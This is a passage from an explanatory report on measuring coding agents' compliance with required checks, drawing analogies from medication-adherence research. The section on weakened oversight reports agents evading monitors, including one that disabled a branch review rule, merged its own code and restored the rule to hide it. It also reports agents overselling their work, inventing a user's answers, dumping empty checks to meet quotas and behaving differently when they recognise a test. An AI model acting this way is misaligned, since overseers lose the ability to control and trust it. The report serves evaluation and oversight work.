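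Evaluators can estimate both kinds of linkage error with test sessions. To estimate s, they run sessions whose transcripts show every edit and the scan that followed it, then measure the share of these links that the analyst recovers from the separate logs. To estimate f, they run sessions without scanner access alongside ordinary ones, then measure the share of edits in the sessions without access that the analyst links to scans, all of which must be false links. The correction, (m − f)/(s − f), has the same form as the one for planted faults and turns the measured 66% back into 70%. Its accuracy depends on how well the test sessions estimate s and f, and if linkage errors differ between harnesses, each harness needs its own estimates.

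## How should batched, repeated and last-minute calls be counted?

After linking check calls to edits, an evaluator must still decide how much credit each call should earn. Suppose three agents each edit 12 files and then make four scan calls within ten seconds, just before they finish. A log that records only the time of each call would look the same for all three.

| Session | What the four calls did | Edits covered by the end |
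|---|---|---|
| A | Each call scanned three of the edited files | 12 of 12 |
| B | Three calls for one file timed out, and a fourth call for the same file succeeded | 1 of 12 |
| C | All four calls scanned an empty folder, because the prompt demanded at least four scans | 0 of 12 |

In session A, the agent batches its calls, so each one covers several edits. In session B, it retries calls, which adds to the count but not to the coverage. In session C, it makes a burst of calls to reach a total, which is called dumping. The raw call ratio is 4/12, or 33%, in all three sessions, which is too low for A and too high for B and C.

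Batched checks get full credit only if the rule allows late checks. If the rule requires a check after each edit and before the next, session A scores 1/12, or 8%, because only the last edit had no other edit between it and its scan.

### What the log must record

After removing duplicate records, an evaluator can tell these sessions apart if the log records which files each call covered, the version of each file, the time and the result. The list of files distinguishes session A from session B. The version, stored as a fingerprint, shows whether a file changed between two scans, so the evaluator won't mistake a required second scan after a repair for a repeat. The result shows which calls finished, and the time shows whether they finished before the deadline.

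These entries should describe what the checking tool received, which may differ from what the agent sent. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026) examined 47,828 shell calls from production sessions. Claude Code's shell tool altered 12.0% of the calls that carried code, escape sequences or long text. When the alteration affected backslashes, the wrong action ran with no reported error in 80.7% of cases. A scan command could therefore reach the scanner with the wrong file path while the transcript shows the right one.

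Listing the files also removes an ambiguity about parallel calls. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) gives each turn a single label, such as "verify", on one benchmark and labels every tool call on another. If an agent scans six files with six calls in one turn, the turn labels show one check and the call labels show six. The choice affects any count of calls but not the number of edits covered. Similarly, the Terminal-Bench rates changed when Zhang and colleagues included checks made in the same turn as the edit.

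### Why agents repeat checks

Repeated checks are common even when nobody has set a quota. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents*, studied 1,200 transcripts of bug-fixing tasks from Claude Code and a simpler harness, Mini-SWE-Agent. When an agent ran the same tests more than once between one code change and the next, they counted every run except the last as a repeat. Depending on the model and harness, 49.67% to 83.00% of tasks contained at least one repeat.

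Hu and colleagues found three common causes of repeated calls. Some agents did not know how to run the project's tests and failed repeatedly. Others reran tests because the output was cut off or unclear. A third group was stuck and kept reconsidering the same diagnosis without changing the code. None of these is an attempt to reach a required number of calls.

This counting rule is a good starting point for measuring compliance, but it keeps the last run whatever its result. In one task, Claude Code ran the same test eight times on unchanged code and kept getting the same module error. The rule would flag the first seven runs and keep the last. If the last run also stopped at the error, it tested nothing, and the agent should get no credit for any of the eight.

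*CARE-PO* (2026), a study of wasteful tool calls on general tasks, uses a narrower definition, in which a call is a repeat only if its tool, arguments and result closely match those of an earlier call. If a test fails and then passes on the same code, Hu and colleagues would flag the first run as a repeat, but the definition in *CARE-PO* would count neither. The second run covers no additional edits, but the evaluator should keep both results because the difference suggests that the test is unreliable.

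Discouraging repeats can also lower the raw call ratio without leaving more work unchecked, so a team that counts calls might mistake the drop for worse compliance. Hu and colleagues gave agents seven general instructions, which included rerunning tests only after a code change or new evidence. On one set of tasks, repeats fell by 38.57% for Sonnet 4.6 in Mini-SWE-Agent and by 4.75% in Claude Code, while the share of tasks solved changed by no more than 1.5 percentage points.

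Agents sometimes retry a call because of a fault outside the model. If a harness alters a correct call and the call fails, the agent may send the same correct call again. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* reports that more than half of production failures were caused by the path between the model and the program, but a judgement based on transcripts alone attributed 95.1% of them to the model.

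### Inhaler dumping in the Lung Health Study

The best-documented case of dumping comes from the Lung Health Study, a five-year medical trial of smoking-cessation counselling and an inhaled drug for people with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), which narrows the airways. In *Unpredictability of deception in compliance with physician-prescribed bronchodilator inhaler use*, Simmons, Nides and colleagues (2000) analysed 101 participants whose inhalers had a device that recorded the date and time of every puff. The participants did not know that the device was monitoring their use.

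Simmons and colleagues counted participants as dumpers if they fired the inhaler more than 100 times within three hours at least once during the first year. Thirty of the 101 participants did so, mostly shortly before a clinic visit. Of another 135, who knew what the device recorded, only one did.

Clinics can estimate inhaler use by weighing the canister, since each puff makes it lighter. The dumpers' canister weights and self-reported use were similar to those of the other participants. Only the timed records showed that the dumpers had followed the schedule less well. The trial's wider programme relied on self-reports and canister weights, the two weaker measures. *Long-term metered-dose inhaler adherence in a clinical trial* (1995) used them to follow 3,923 participants over two years.

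Participants are unlikely to have taken more than 100 puffs in three hours as treatment. The schedule called for three sets of puffs a day, so if each set was two puffs, a dumper used up more than two weeks' medicine in that time. The 30% figure may also be too low, because the threshold is high enough that a participant who fired 60 puffs before a visit would not count as a dumper.

The contrast between 30 of 101 and one of 135 suggests that people rarely dump when they know the record includes times. But the groups may also have differed in the feedback they received. *Improving medication adherence in chronic obstructive pulmonary disease*, a review, describes a feedback trial within the same study. The informed group received printouts of their inhaler use and discussed them with a health educator, while the control group learned only that the device recorded the amount of drug used.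 If these are the same participants, feedback may explain part of the contrast, and the control group had a reason to make the amount look right.

Simmons and colleagues could not predict who would dump from age, smoking status, lung function or any other characteristic they examined. With only 30 dumpers, they could easily have missed a moderate association. Still, an evaluator looking for dumping should check the timed record of every agent, not just those that seem unreliable.

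### Why timing alone does not prove intent

Bursts of inhaler use can have innocent causes. Zabczyk and Blakey (2021), in *The Effect of Connected “Smart” Inhalers on Medication Adherence*, describe a trial of 110 people with asthma that recorded 53 occasions when someone used at least ten puffs of their preventive inhaler in one day. A quarter of these were on the day of a clinic visit, which is probably too high a share to be a coincidence because clinic days are rare. But the rest fell on other days, and Zabczyk and Blakey point out that patients may take extra doses because they feel unwell.

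For a coding agent, the equivalent of the clinic visit is the end of the session or a completion gate. A burst of calls at that point could be dumping, as in session C, an honest final check, or a series of retries. The contents of the calls help narrow down the possibilities, because calls that cover no changed files don't check the work. But the contents don't show why the agent made the calls. For example, an agent might scan an empty folder because it has the wrong path.

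Evaluators can test the effect of a quota by giving the agent the same tasks with no minimum, a minimum of four calls and a minimum of eight. If the agent makes about four useless calls when the minimum is four and about eight when it is eight, the quota is causing them. That is enough reason to change the rule, whether or not the agent meant to deceive anyone.

Medical researchers have also improved on timestamps by recording what happened at each use. *A Method to Assess Adherence in Inhaler Use* (D'Arcy, MacHale and colleagues, 2014) describes inhalers fitted with microphones. The recordings distinguished a patient who inhaled two doses in a row from one who moved the lever twice and wasted a dose. *A novel statistical method for assessing effective adherence to medication* (Greene, Costello and colleagues, 2018) cites a study of COPD patients who took 59.8% of their expected doses by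 count, but only 22.6% once the researchers accounted for errors in technique.

### Pocket dosing

Counts can also make people look less compliant than they are. In pocket dosing, a patient removes several doses from the bottle at once and carries them for later. Suppose someone prescribed two doses a day removes both each morning and swallows each on time. Over 30 days, an electronic bottle cap records 30 openings for 60 doses, or 50% adherence, although the patient missed none.

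Bova, Fennie and colleagues (2005), in *Use of electronic monitoring devices to measure antiretroviral adherence*, asked 128 adults with HIV how they used their monitoring caps. Forty-one percent had taken out more than one dose at a time, which lowers the count, and 26% had opened the bottle without taking the medicine, which raises it. The researchers concluded that the caps may underestimate adherence. These are percentages of patients, not of openings, so they do not measure the size of the error.

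Some HIV studies correct for pocket dosing by asking patients about it. In the protocol for *Supporting Treatment Adherence Readiness through Training (START) for patients with HIV*, researchers ask about the past two weeks and adjust the cap's count of openings for doses removed together and openings without a dose. It cites earlier work in which this adjustment strengthened the link between measured adherence and the amount of virus in the blood.

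A batched check call creates the same undercount, since one scan of four edited files counts as one call for four edits. Correcting it is easier with agents because the scanner can list the files, so nobody has to remember them.

### Measuring how long work waits for a check

A timely rate gives no credit for late checks, so it treats an edit checked one edit late like an edit checked 14 edits late. Average waiting time keeps this difference. An edit's wait is the number of further edits the agent makes before a check covers it. If each check covers every edit since the previous check, a run of g edits that ends with a check has a total wait of:

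0 + 1 + … + (g − 1) = g(g − 1)/2

One agent might check after each of edits 1 to 5 and then only after edit 20, while another checks after edits 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20. The first agent's edits 1 to 5 have no wait, and its run of 15 edits from 6 to 20 has a total wait of 15 × 14/2, or 105. Each of the second agent's five runs of four edits has a total wait of 4 × 3/2, or 6, so its total is 30.

| | Checks after edits 1–5 and 20 | Checks after every fourth edit |
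|---|---|---|
| Edits checked before the next edit | 6/20 = 30% | 5/20 = 25% |
| Average wait | 105/20 = 5.25 edits | 30/20 = 1.5 edits |
| Longest wait | 14 edits | 3 edits |

The agent that checks after every fourth edit has the lower timely rate but leaves much less work unchecked. The average wait equals the average number of unchecked edits already in the code when the agent makes a new one. The agent with the 30% rate makes edit 20 on top of 14 unchecked edits, whereas the other agent never builds on more than three. If edit 6 introduces a flaw, the agent with the 30% rate makes 14 more edits before the scan can find it, and the other makes two.

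The pattern of missed doses matters in medicine for a similar reason. Brennan, Mulvey and colleagues (2021) explain in *A Clinical Perspective on the Role of Electronic Devices* that, of two patients who each take 75% of their doses over 28 days, one who misses every fourth dose loses only a little of the drug's effect, while the effect steadily declines in one who misses a whole week.

Greene and colleagues turned this idea into a measure, the share of time that the estimated drug concentration stays above a useful level. Among 204 people with COPD, a one-standard-deviation increase in this share was associated with 48% lower odds of a flare-up, compared with 31% for the best earlier measure. The margins of error overlap widely, so the new measure may not be better.

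A team could set a similar threshold for agents, such as no more than three unchecked edits before any new one. The agent that checks every fourth edit meets this limit for all 20 edits. The other agent meets it only for edits 1 to 9, or 45% of them.

The average wait can mislead when some edits are never checked. Suppose the agent with the long gap also skips its last check, leaving edits 6 to 20 unchecked. Averaging over only the checked edits would lower the wait from 5.25 to zero, so the agent would score better for checking less. Counting each unchecked edit's wait up to the end of the session would keep the average at 5.25, the same as if the agent had made the last check. The share of edits never checked, here 15 of 20 (75%), therefore has to appear beside the average wait.

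The calculation also assumes that each check covers every edit since the last one. If a scan covers only one file, only the edits to that file count as checked. Where other people can access unchecked code, minutes are a better measure of the wait than edits. If an agent makes one edit and scans it an hour later without making any others, the wait is zero edits, but a colleague could have copied the unchecked code during that hour.

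### Comparing the counting rules

The choice of counting rule can reverse the ranking of two agents. The table below compares the agent from the original 20-edit session, which made its 13 calls after edit 20, to the agent that checks after every fourth edit. It assumes the last calls cover all the earlier edits, and both agents deploy their code (put it into live use) after edit 10 and again after the final check.

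| Counting rule | Original session | Check after every fourth edit |
|---|---|---|
| One credit per call | 18/20 = 90% | 5/20 = 25% |
| One credit per edit covered, however late | 20/20 = 100% | 20/20 = 100% |
| One credit per block of five edits with a check | 2/4 = 50% | 4/4 = 100% |
| One credit per edit covered before its deployment | 15/20 = 75% | 18/20 = 90% |

Counting one credit per call is useful for a team that wants to know how heavily agents use the scanner or what it costs. It is a poor measure of compliance because an agent can raise its score by repeating any call. *Comparative Long-Term Effect of Three Anti-P2Y12 Drugs after Percutaneous Angioplasty*, a study of heart patients, acknowledges the same weakness in dividing bottle openings by prescribed doses. That ratio cannot distinguish a patient who takes the medicine regularly from one who makes up for missed doses with extra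 ones.

Giving one credit for each edit that a scan covers measures whether the agent checked its work before delivering it. An agent can score 100% with a single scan at the end, even if most of the scanner's rules are switched off.

Counting at most one check per time window suits a rule meant to keep checks regular. The window can be a block of edits, as in the table, or a fixed period. According to *Digital remote maintenance inhaler adherence interventions in COPD*, a systematic review, five studies calculated adherence from the number of doses taken but capped each day at 100%. Suppose a patient should take two doses a day for ten days, but takes none for nine days and discharges 20 on the tenth. Adherence is 100% without the daily cap and 10% with it.

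An agent can still cheat this rule, though less easily than it can cheat a total. *Medication Adherence Measures*, an overview of methods, explains that a patient who wants to deceive a cap that records when the bottle is opened must open it on schedule every day, whereas deceiving a pill count takes less effort. An agent can keep up this kind of pretence with little effort by making one empty call in every window. It can also check at the start of a window and make its riskiest edits afterwards. Requiring each call to cover all the edits since the last one prevents empty calls, and measuring how long edits wait for a check exposes the early ones.

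When a check exists to prevent harm, it makes sense to give no credit for running it after an irreversible action, such as deploying code, deleting data or sending a message to customers. In the original session, edits 6 to 10 went live without a scan, and the calls after edit 20 came too late to stop them. The result of the check must also arrive before the action. *CUA-SWE* (2026), a benchmark in which agents inspect the visual interface of the software they edit, counts a repeat inspection only if the edited version is running, the agent exercises the relevant behaviour, and the agent receives the resulting observation before it submits its work. By that standard, a scan that starts before a deployment and finishes after it earns no credit.

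An agent can still satisfy the deployment rule by leaving every check until the last moment, so a team that also wants early detection needs to measure the average wait too. The rule fails altogether if a deployment is not logged as one, as can happen when an agent copies files to a live server with an ordinary shell command. Recording every write to the live server, whatever command made it, prevents this.

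## How much work never reaches the log?

The fleet's matched compliance rate of 70% covers only the 10,000 edits in its work log. The 500 check calls from unlogged sessions suggest that the agents also did other work. Work-log coverage is the share of all relevant work that appears in the work log. If the agents made 12,500 edits in total, coverage was 80%, and the 7,000 matched edits are 56% of the total.

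Leaving out the 2,500 unlogged edits would not change the rate if agents had checked them as often as the logged ones. But scanning 70% of them one at a time would take 1,750 calls, and the check log contains only 500 calls that could have been for those edits.

### Why work is missing

Some work is missing from the log because no tool was built to record it. Prempti, the monitor described in the first section, logs an agent's tool calls but not what the resulting programs do, as its developers acknowledge in Falco's *Introducing Prempti*. Suppose an agent writes a script that changes 40 files, then runs it. Prempti would log the two calls that wrote and ran the script, so a work log built from its records would show one edit, the script itself, instead of 41. According to CNCF, Prempti also supported only Claude Code at its launch, with Codex support planned, so a company using both would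 have needed another source of records for its Codex sessions.

Other work goes missing by accident, for example when a computer crashes before uploading its log. If the harness numbers its entries, a gap in the numbers reveals the loss. Accidents can still distort the rate, because long sessions have more time to crash and may also be the ones in which agents stop checking.

Work can also move outside the log. A developer may switch to a harness that the company doesn't record, or an agent may pass part of the job to an outside service. The reason may be cost or convenience, and evaluators can't tell from a missing record whether anyone meant to avoid the log. This kind of gap is likely to distort the rate most, because work done elsewhere may also lack the checking rule or the scanner. Evaluators should treat this work as missing data and estimate how much there is and how far it could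 change the result.

### Medicine bought outside the insurance record

Medical researchers often use insurance claims to measure whether patients take their medicine as prescribed, but claims omit medicine that patients obtained some other way. Cepeda, Fife and colleagues (2017), in *Quantification of missing prescriptions in commercial claims databases*, linked the claims of 1.4 million Americans to a pharmacy database that recorded purchases however the patient paid. For 25% of the purchases, they found no claim for the same class of medicine within seven days. Claims were missing for all of the purchases made by 19% of people and for some of the purchases made by another 13%.

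Patients paid for only 14% of the missing purchases themselves. The researchers had expected cash sales to explain much of the gap, because many American pharmacies sell common medicines for about $4, which can be less than the patient's share of an insured purchase. Commercial insurers paid for about 60% of the missing purchases, and nearly half of those involved people with more than one insurance plan. A company that finds unlogged edits should similarly look for ordinary explanations, such as a second account, before concluding that someone avoided the log.

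Even a modest gap in the records can change a measured adherence rate considerably. Pauly, Talbert and Brown (2017), in *Empirical Assessment of the Impact of Low-Cost Generic Programs*, used a national survey to identify purchases that insurers would not have seen. Among privately insured people taking ACE inhibitors, a class of blood-pressure medicine, 54.3% had enough medicine for at least 80% of days, based on the purchases insurers could see. Including the unseen purchases raised this to 64.2%, although the average share of days covered rose only from 80% to 82%. Another 18.1% of users bought all their ACE inhibitors through low-cost programmes, so an insurer would not have known that they took the medicine.

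Edits missing from the log usually raise an agent's measured compliance, because edits are counted in the denominator. Missing purchases have the opposite effect on measured adherence, because purchases are counted in the numerator.

### A second record of the work

To measure how much work a log is missing, evaluators need an independent record, such as version control history. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 coding-agent sessions from public software projects and their linked commits. They measured how much of the agents' code developers kept by replaying the logged edits in order and comparing the result with the committed files.

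An evaluator can use the same kind of replay to look for edits missing from the log. If a committed file contains a change that no logged edit explains, then a person or a program made the change, or the log lost an edit. The comparison doesn't show which of these happened. It is also harder when one session spans several commits or several sessions contribute to one commit. Because of this overlap, Baumann and colleagues could link committed lines unambiguously to a session in only 47.7% of sessions.

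Version control gives a denominator of commits or changed lines. To count edits, a company needs a file recorder that records each file change and the program that made it. The recorder should run separately from the harness, so that one crash doesn't stop both records. The evaluator then has to remove edits made by people and make sure both records define an edit the same way.

### Estimating what both records missed

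Suppose the fleet's file recorder holds 11,000 edits by agents, and the analyst finds 8,800 of them in the work log.

| | In the file recorder | Not in the file recorder |
|---|---|---|
| In the work log | 8,800 | 1,200 |
| Not in the work log | 2,200 | Unknown |

The two records contain 12,200 different edits between them. Capture–recapture, a method that ecologists first used to count animals, estimates the number in the empty cell. The work log holds 8,800 of the recorder's 11,000 edits, or 80%. If it also holds 80% of all edits, then its 10,000 edits imply a total of 12,500. *Estimating the number of homeless deaths in France, 2008–2010* gives the general formula, in which N<sub>A</sub> and N<sub>B</sub> are the counts in the two records and N<sub>AB</sub> is the number in both:

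N = N<sub>A</sub> × N<sub>B</sub> / N<sub>AB</sub> = 10,000 × 11,000 / 8,800 = 12,500

Subtracting the 12,200 known edits from the estimated total of 12,500 leaves 300 that neither record contains. *Capture-recapture analysis of all-cause mortality data in Bohol, Philippines* calculates the number missing from both records directly, by multiplying the number found only in the first record by the number found only in the second, then dividing by the number found in both. For these edits, that gives 1,200 × 2,200 / 8,800 = 300.

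With counts this large, chance has little effect on the estimate. The formula in *Hepatitis A surveillance* gives a 95% confidence interval of about 12,460 to 12,540. Matching errors matter more. If the analyst failed to match 10% of the shared edits, the overlap would fall to 7,920 and the estimated total would rise to 13,889.

### When the same work escapes both records

The calculation assumes that the records are independent, meaning that an edit's presence in one doesn't affect its chance of being in the other. It also assumes that all edits are equally likely to be recorded. According to *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country*, neither assumption can be tested directly.

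The estimate is too low when the same cause keeps work out of both records. Suppose the agents made another 2,500 edits in a cloud service where the company had installed neither the work log nor the file recorder. The three counts would stay the same, so the estimate would still be 12,500, but the true total would be 15,000.

The same problem arises if both records work in the cloud, but badly. The following figures add up to the fleet's totals.

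| | Work log | File recorder | Both | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptops | 9,000 | 9,500 | 8,550 | 10,000 |
| Cloud sessions | 1,000 | 1,500 | 250 | 6,000 |
| Combined counts | 10,000 | 11,000 | 8,800 | 12,500 |

The separate estimates add up to 16,000 edits, 3,500 more than the estimate from the combined counts. An edit in one record probably came from a laptop, which makes it more likely to be in the other record too. Researchers studying homeless deaths in France looked for this problem by comparing their two sources by sex, age, season, place and region of death, and made separate estimates where the sources differed. For agents, researchers could compare the records by harness, machine type and session length.

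Records can also depend on each other because they share an origin. In the Philippine study, two sources were so closely connected that the researchers merged them into one "official" source and compared it with church records. A harness's transcript and a log written by its hooks should likewise count as one record, because both stop if the harness does.

*Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends using at least three sources, because a third lets researchers assess the dependence between the other two. For agents, the third source could be the build server's copies of the code. But even with three sources, the data never determine how many cases are missing from all of them without some further assumption, as Sun, Van Baelen and colleagues (2020) explain in *Partial identification and dependence-robust confidence intervals for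 capture-recapture surveys*.

Sun and colleagues therefore suggest choosing a plausible range for the dependence and reporting the resulting range of totals. They used this approach to estimate how many people inject drugs in Brussels. With two records, an odds ratio can measure the dependence. A ratio of 1 means the records are independent, while a ratio of 5 means the odds of finding an edit in the file recorder are five times as high if it is in the work log as if it isn't. The number of edits missing from both records is the odds ratio multiplied by 300.

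### Bounds on the fleet's compliance rate

If there were 12,500 edits in total and no unlogged edit was checked, compliance is 7,000/12,500, or 56%. If each of the 500 unmatched calls covered one unlogged edit, compliance is 7,500/12,500, or 60%. Dependence between the records lowers both figures.

| Odds ratio | Edits missing from both records | Total edits | Work-log coverage | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
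| 1 | 300 | 12,500 | 80% | 56–60% |
| 2 | 600 | 12,800 | 78% | 55–59% |
| 5 | 1,500 | 13,700 | 73% | 51–55% |
| 10 | 3,000 | 15,200 | 66% | 46–49% |

An evaluator who considers any ratio from 1 to 5 plausible should report compliance of 51–60%. If the records tend to cover different work, the ratio is below 1 and compliance is slightly higher. This alone can't raise compliance above 61%, because the two records already contain 12,200 edits.

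Batched calls would raise the upper bound much more. If each of the 500 calls scanned five unlogged edits, the agents would have checked all 2,500 of them, and compliance would be 9,500/12,500, or 76%.

The analyst may also have misclassified some of the 1,500 calls counted as duplicates. A work log may include a session but omit some of its edits, such as those made by a shell command. A scan before an omitted edit and another after it could look like duplicates even though the code had changed. If every apparent duplicate had covered a different unlogged edit, the upper bound would be 9,000/12,500, or 72%. Stored copies of a single call can't have covered different edits, and file fingerprints would show which of the other calls scanned new code.

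The lower bound depends on the 7,000 matches between individual calls and edits, so any false matches would reduce it. The upper bound also assumes that the check log is complete. If the log is missing calls, some of the 3,000 logged edits with no matching scan may have been checked.

The file recorder captured 2,200 of the unlogged edits, so the analyst can narrow the range by comparing their fingerprints with those of the 500 unmatched scans. If 300 of the scans match one edit each, the agents checked at least 7,300 edits, which raises the lower bound to 58%. The other 200 scans could still have covered edits missing from both records, so the upper bound stays at 60%.

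### Weakened oversight in recorded sessions

Agents sometimes interfere with checks in recorded sessions. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* measured how often this happened in 8,600 real sessions, some from the public SWE-chat dataset and some from Transluce's own work. It looked for monitor evasion, where the agent weakens monitoring or review without the user's permission, and overselling, where the agent makes its work sound more complete or better tested than the evidence supports.

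A language model, Opus 5, judged each transcript against written criteria. Claude Fable drafted the criteria from a description of each behaviour and some examples, and the researchers revised them. They tried the criteria on 100 random sessions, inspected cases that the judge called severe, and compared the judge's results with a small human-labelled set. They had a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, argue that the behaviour was absent in each severe case and then decide whether to overturn the judgement. The researchers reviewed the disagreements and revised the criteria again.

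A case was severe if the misconduct was flagrant or had serious consequences. In one severe case, an agent removed the review requirement from a project's main branch, merged its own changes and then restored the requirement, so the final settings showed nothing wrong. The session described earlier, in which an agent invented a user's answers to 16 questions, was a severe case of overselling.

| Behaviour | Public sessions, all cases | Public sessions, severe | Internal sessions, all cases | Internal sessions, severe |
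|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor evasion | 14.7% | 1.9% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| Overselling | 34.7% | 1.8% | 5.7% | 0.1% |

The severe rates are probably more reliable than the totals, because the second model reviewed only the severe cases. That review could remove false alarms but not find cases that the judge had missed. Under the criteria, the judge was also not supposed to call a case severe when the evidence was unclear. Correcting the rates for the judge's errors would require a larger sample labelled by people.

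These are shares of sessions, not of required checks, and many sessions had no monitoring or review to evade. If half of the public sessions had some, severe evasion would have occurred in 3.8% of those. One user accounted for 41 of the roughly 95 severe evasion cases, and without them the rate across all public sessions would be about 1.1%. Transluce suggests that this user's detailed review rules may have given agents more opportunities to break them. A project with strict rules can therefore appear to have worse agents than a project with none.

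The study can't reliably rank models. Overselling appeared in 62.2% of the 37 sessions with Haiku 4.5 and 17.4% of the 46 with Opus 4.7, but these samples are small compared with the 3,741 sessions for Opus 4.6. People also chose different models for different tasks, so even with large samples, differences in the rates could come from the tasks rather than the models. A fair comparison would give every model the same tasks.

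### What transcripts leave out

A rate based on transcripts counts only recorded sessions. The public dataset contains sessions from developers who chose to publish their logs, and about 16% of the sessions come from the project that makes the logging tool. It also omits sessions whose output the user abandoned entirely, because the tool stores a log only when there is a commit. Baumann and colleagues calculated that if 20% of all sessions were missing for this reason and each deserved a score of zero, the average success rating would fall from 73.2 to 58.6 out of 100.

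Under the same assumption, the rate of severe evasion is very uncertain. If the 4,990 public sessions that the judge assessed were 80% of the total, about 1,250 sessions would be unrecorded. The rate across all sessions would be 1.5% if none of those contained severe evasion and 21.5% if all of them did. Neither extreme is likely, but the transcripts can't show where the true figure lies. The large difference between the public and internal sessions is a reason not to assume that unrecorded sessions resemble recorded ones.

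Like Prempti's log, a transcript may omit what a program did after the agent started it. Skipped steps are hard to detect even when the transcript is complete. Transluce found that spotting a missing required review meant checking the entire transcript. It chose not to measure laziness, partly because it is hard to prove that an agent failed to do something.

An agent that moves work outside the log may leave no transcript of it for a judge to read. More successful evasion could therefore lower the measured rate of evasion. A low rate is reassuring only if an independent record, such as the file recorder's, shows that little work is missing.

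## What does a high compliance rate say about safety?

If the fleet's compliance rate rose to 95% and the count were accurate, the company would know only that its agents scanned most of their edits in the sessions it measured. The agents might scan less often elsewhere or break rules that leave no trace in a log, and the scans might not make the software any safer.

### Does monitoring change behaviour?

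Measurement reactivity is a change in behaviour that the measurement itself causes. The kidney-transplant study described earlier suggested it, but had no unmonitored group for comparison. *Does Electronic Monitoring Influence Adherence to Medication?* (Sutton, Kinmonth and colleagues, 2014) reports a trial that included an unmonitored group. The researchers randomly assigned 226 adults with type 2 diabetes to receive their main glucose-lowering tablets either in a bottle that recorded each opening or in ordinary packaging. Nurses told the first group that the bottle counted openings. After eight weeks, the researchers compared the groups' answers to an adherence questionnaire and their HbA1c, a blood test that reflects recent blood sugar.

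The monitored group scored 0.4 points higher on the questionnaire, which runs from 5 to 25 (95% confidence interval −0.1 to 0.8). Its HbA1c was 1.02 mmol/mol lower, with an interval from 2.73 lower to 0.71 higher. Both results point towards slightly better adherence under monitoring, but neither is statistically significant. Sutton and colleagues concluded that any effect was small but still recommended electronic monitoring.

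The trial could easily have missed a short-lived effect, because the questionnaire asked only about the past month. Patients also began with an average score of 23.6 out of 25, which left little room for improvement. Ordinary packaging records nothing, so the researchers had to rely on self-reports, which correlated only weakly with the bottle records (0.27). Two earlier randomized trials gave mixed results. In one, monitored patients collected 82% of their lithium refills, compared with 69% for unmonitored patients, but three other measures showed no significant difference. The other trial, of 120 people with HIV, found no effect.

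The diabetes trial gives no estimate for coding agents. The comparison suggested earlier, in which only some prompts mention the log, avoids the trial's main weakness because the harness can record both groups in full. Evaluators should choose at random which prompts mention the log.

### Agents that recognise a test

An agent may work out that it is being tested even if its prompt doesn't mention a test. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. Nolan (2025), in *‘I think you’re testing me’*, reported that it was common in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, relayed a finding from OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of it than GPT-6 Astra. According to the news site Forkast, the testing organisation Apollo Research found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra samples at high reasoning effort.

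The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, studied a setting closer to required checks. It tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI laboratory, and found no confirmed cases of sabotage. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Opus 4.5 could both distinguish a test from real use when prompted, though the Opus version showed less awareness of being tested than Sonnet when unprompted. Both models are older than GPT-6 Astra.

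None of these results compares how often agents make required checks when they recognise a test and when they don't. They show that the rate in a test could differ from the rate in real use, but not whether it does or in which direction. An agent that suspects a test might check more carefully because it expects to be graded, or skip the checks because nobody will use the code.

Evaluators can at least calculate how much awareness could matter. Let q be the share of test sessions in which the agent recognises the test, a its compliance rate in those sessions, and u its rate in the others. With equal numbers of check opportunities per session, the measured rate is:

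m = q × a + (1 − q) × u

Suppose an agent makes the required check in 90% of test runs and recognises the test in 41% of them. In the runs where it believes the work is real, its compliance rate must be between 83% and 100%. The rate is 83% if the agent makes every check when it recognises the test. If it instead recognises the test in 90% of runs, with the same overall compliance rate, its compliance rate when it believes the work is real could be anything from 0% to 100%, so the test provides no information about that rate.

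The true value of q may be higher than the measured one, because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has. Mowshowitz describes GPT-6 Astra as aware "including silently". The 41.1% also comes from one set of tests, and a more realistic set might give a lower figure. OpenAI cautions in a September 2026 update to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings, and that readers should consider the awareness findings alongside such a result. The same caution applies when an agent misses no checks in a test. Test awareness is less of a problem for logs from real projects, although a model can also mistake real work for a test.

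### Rules that are easy to count

Even on real projects, a compliance rate covers only the rules for which someone can count how often the agent complied. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (Nepal, Soh and colleagues, 2027), released in September 2026 ahead of a 2027 conference, compared an agent's behaviour with every kind of instruction in its prompt. The agent guided people through four sessions of career reflection. It ran on GPT-4o, which is much older than current coding models, and it wrote no software.

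The agent wrote 9,317 of the 17,930 turns in the audit, and the participants wrote the rest. Two people coded a sample, and the researchers then labeled every turn with language models that had matched the human coders. The trial had two phases, each with its own participants and version of the prompt.

| Instruction | Phase | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Keep replies to one or two sentences | Second | 72% of replies fitted the limit |
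| Follow the script for ending a session | Second | Did so in 98% of sessions |
| Ask one question at a time | First | Asked several in 39% of turns |
| Obtain at least 15 responses per session | First | Reached 15 in 7% of sessions |
| Don't be overly agreeable or praise automatically | Second | Praised in 51.7% of turns |
| Ask gently challenging questions | Second | Challenged in 1.2% of turns |

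Nepal and colleagues conclude that the agent followed only rules that are easy to check, and no rules about manner. The third and fourth rows and the 4% rate for personal-data scans in *The Compliance Gap* show that agents can also break rules that are easy to check.

The evidence about challenging questions is strong, because the rate was 1.1% in the first phase, when the prompt did not ask for them, and 1.2% in the second, when it did. The 51.7% praise rate is harder to interpret. It isn't a rate of violations, because the prompt prohibited only automatic praise. Better evidence is that the agent praised participants about half the time whether they were exploring options, describing a difficulty or giving a minimal answer. However, praise fell from 84% of turns in the first phase to 52% in the second, when the wording was firmer, so the instruction may have had some effect.

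A coding agent's prompt might require a scan after each edit and also tell the agent to consider how an attacker could misuse the change. The check log can show that the agent ran the scan after 95% of edits, but that is no evidence that it considered misuse. If considering misuse matters more for safety, the 95% may reassure people more than it should.

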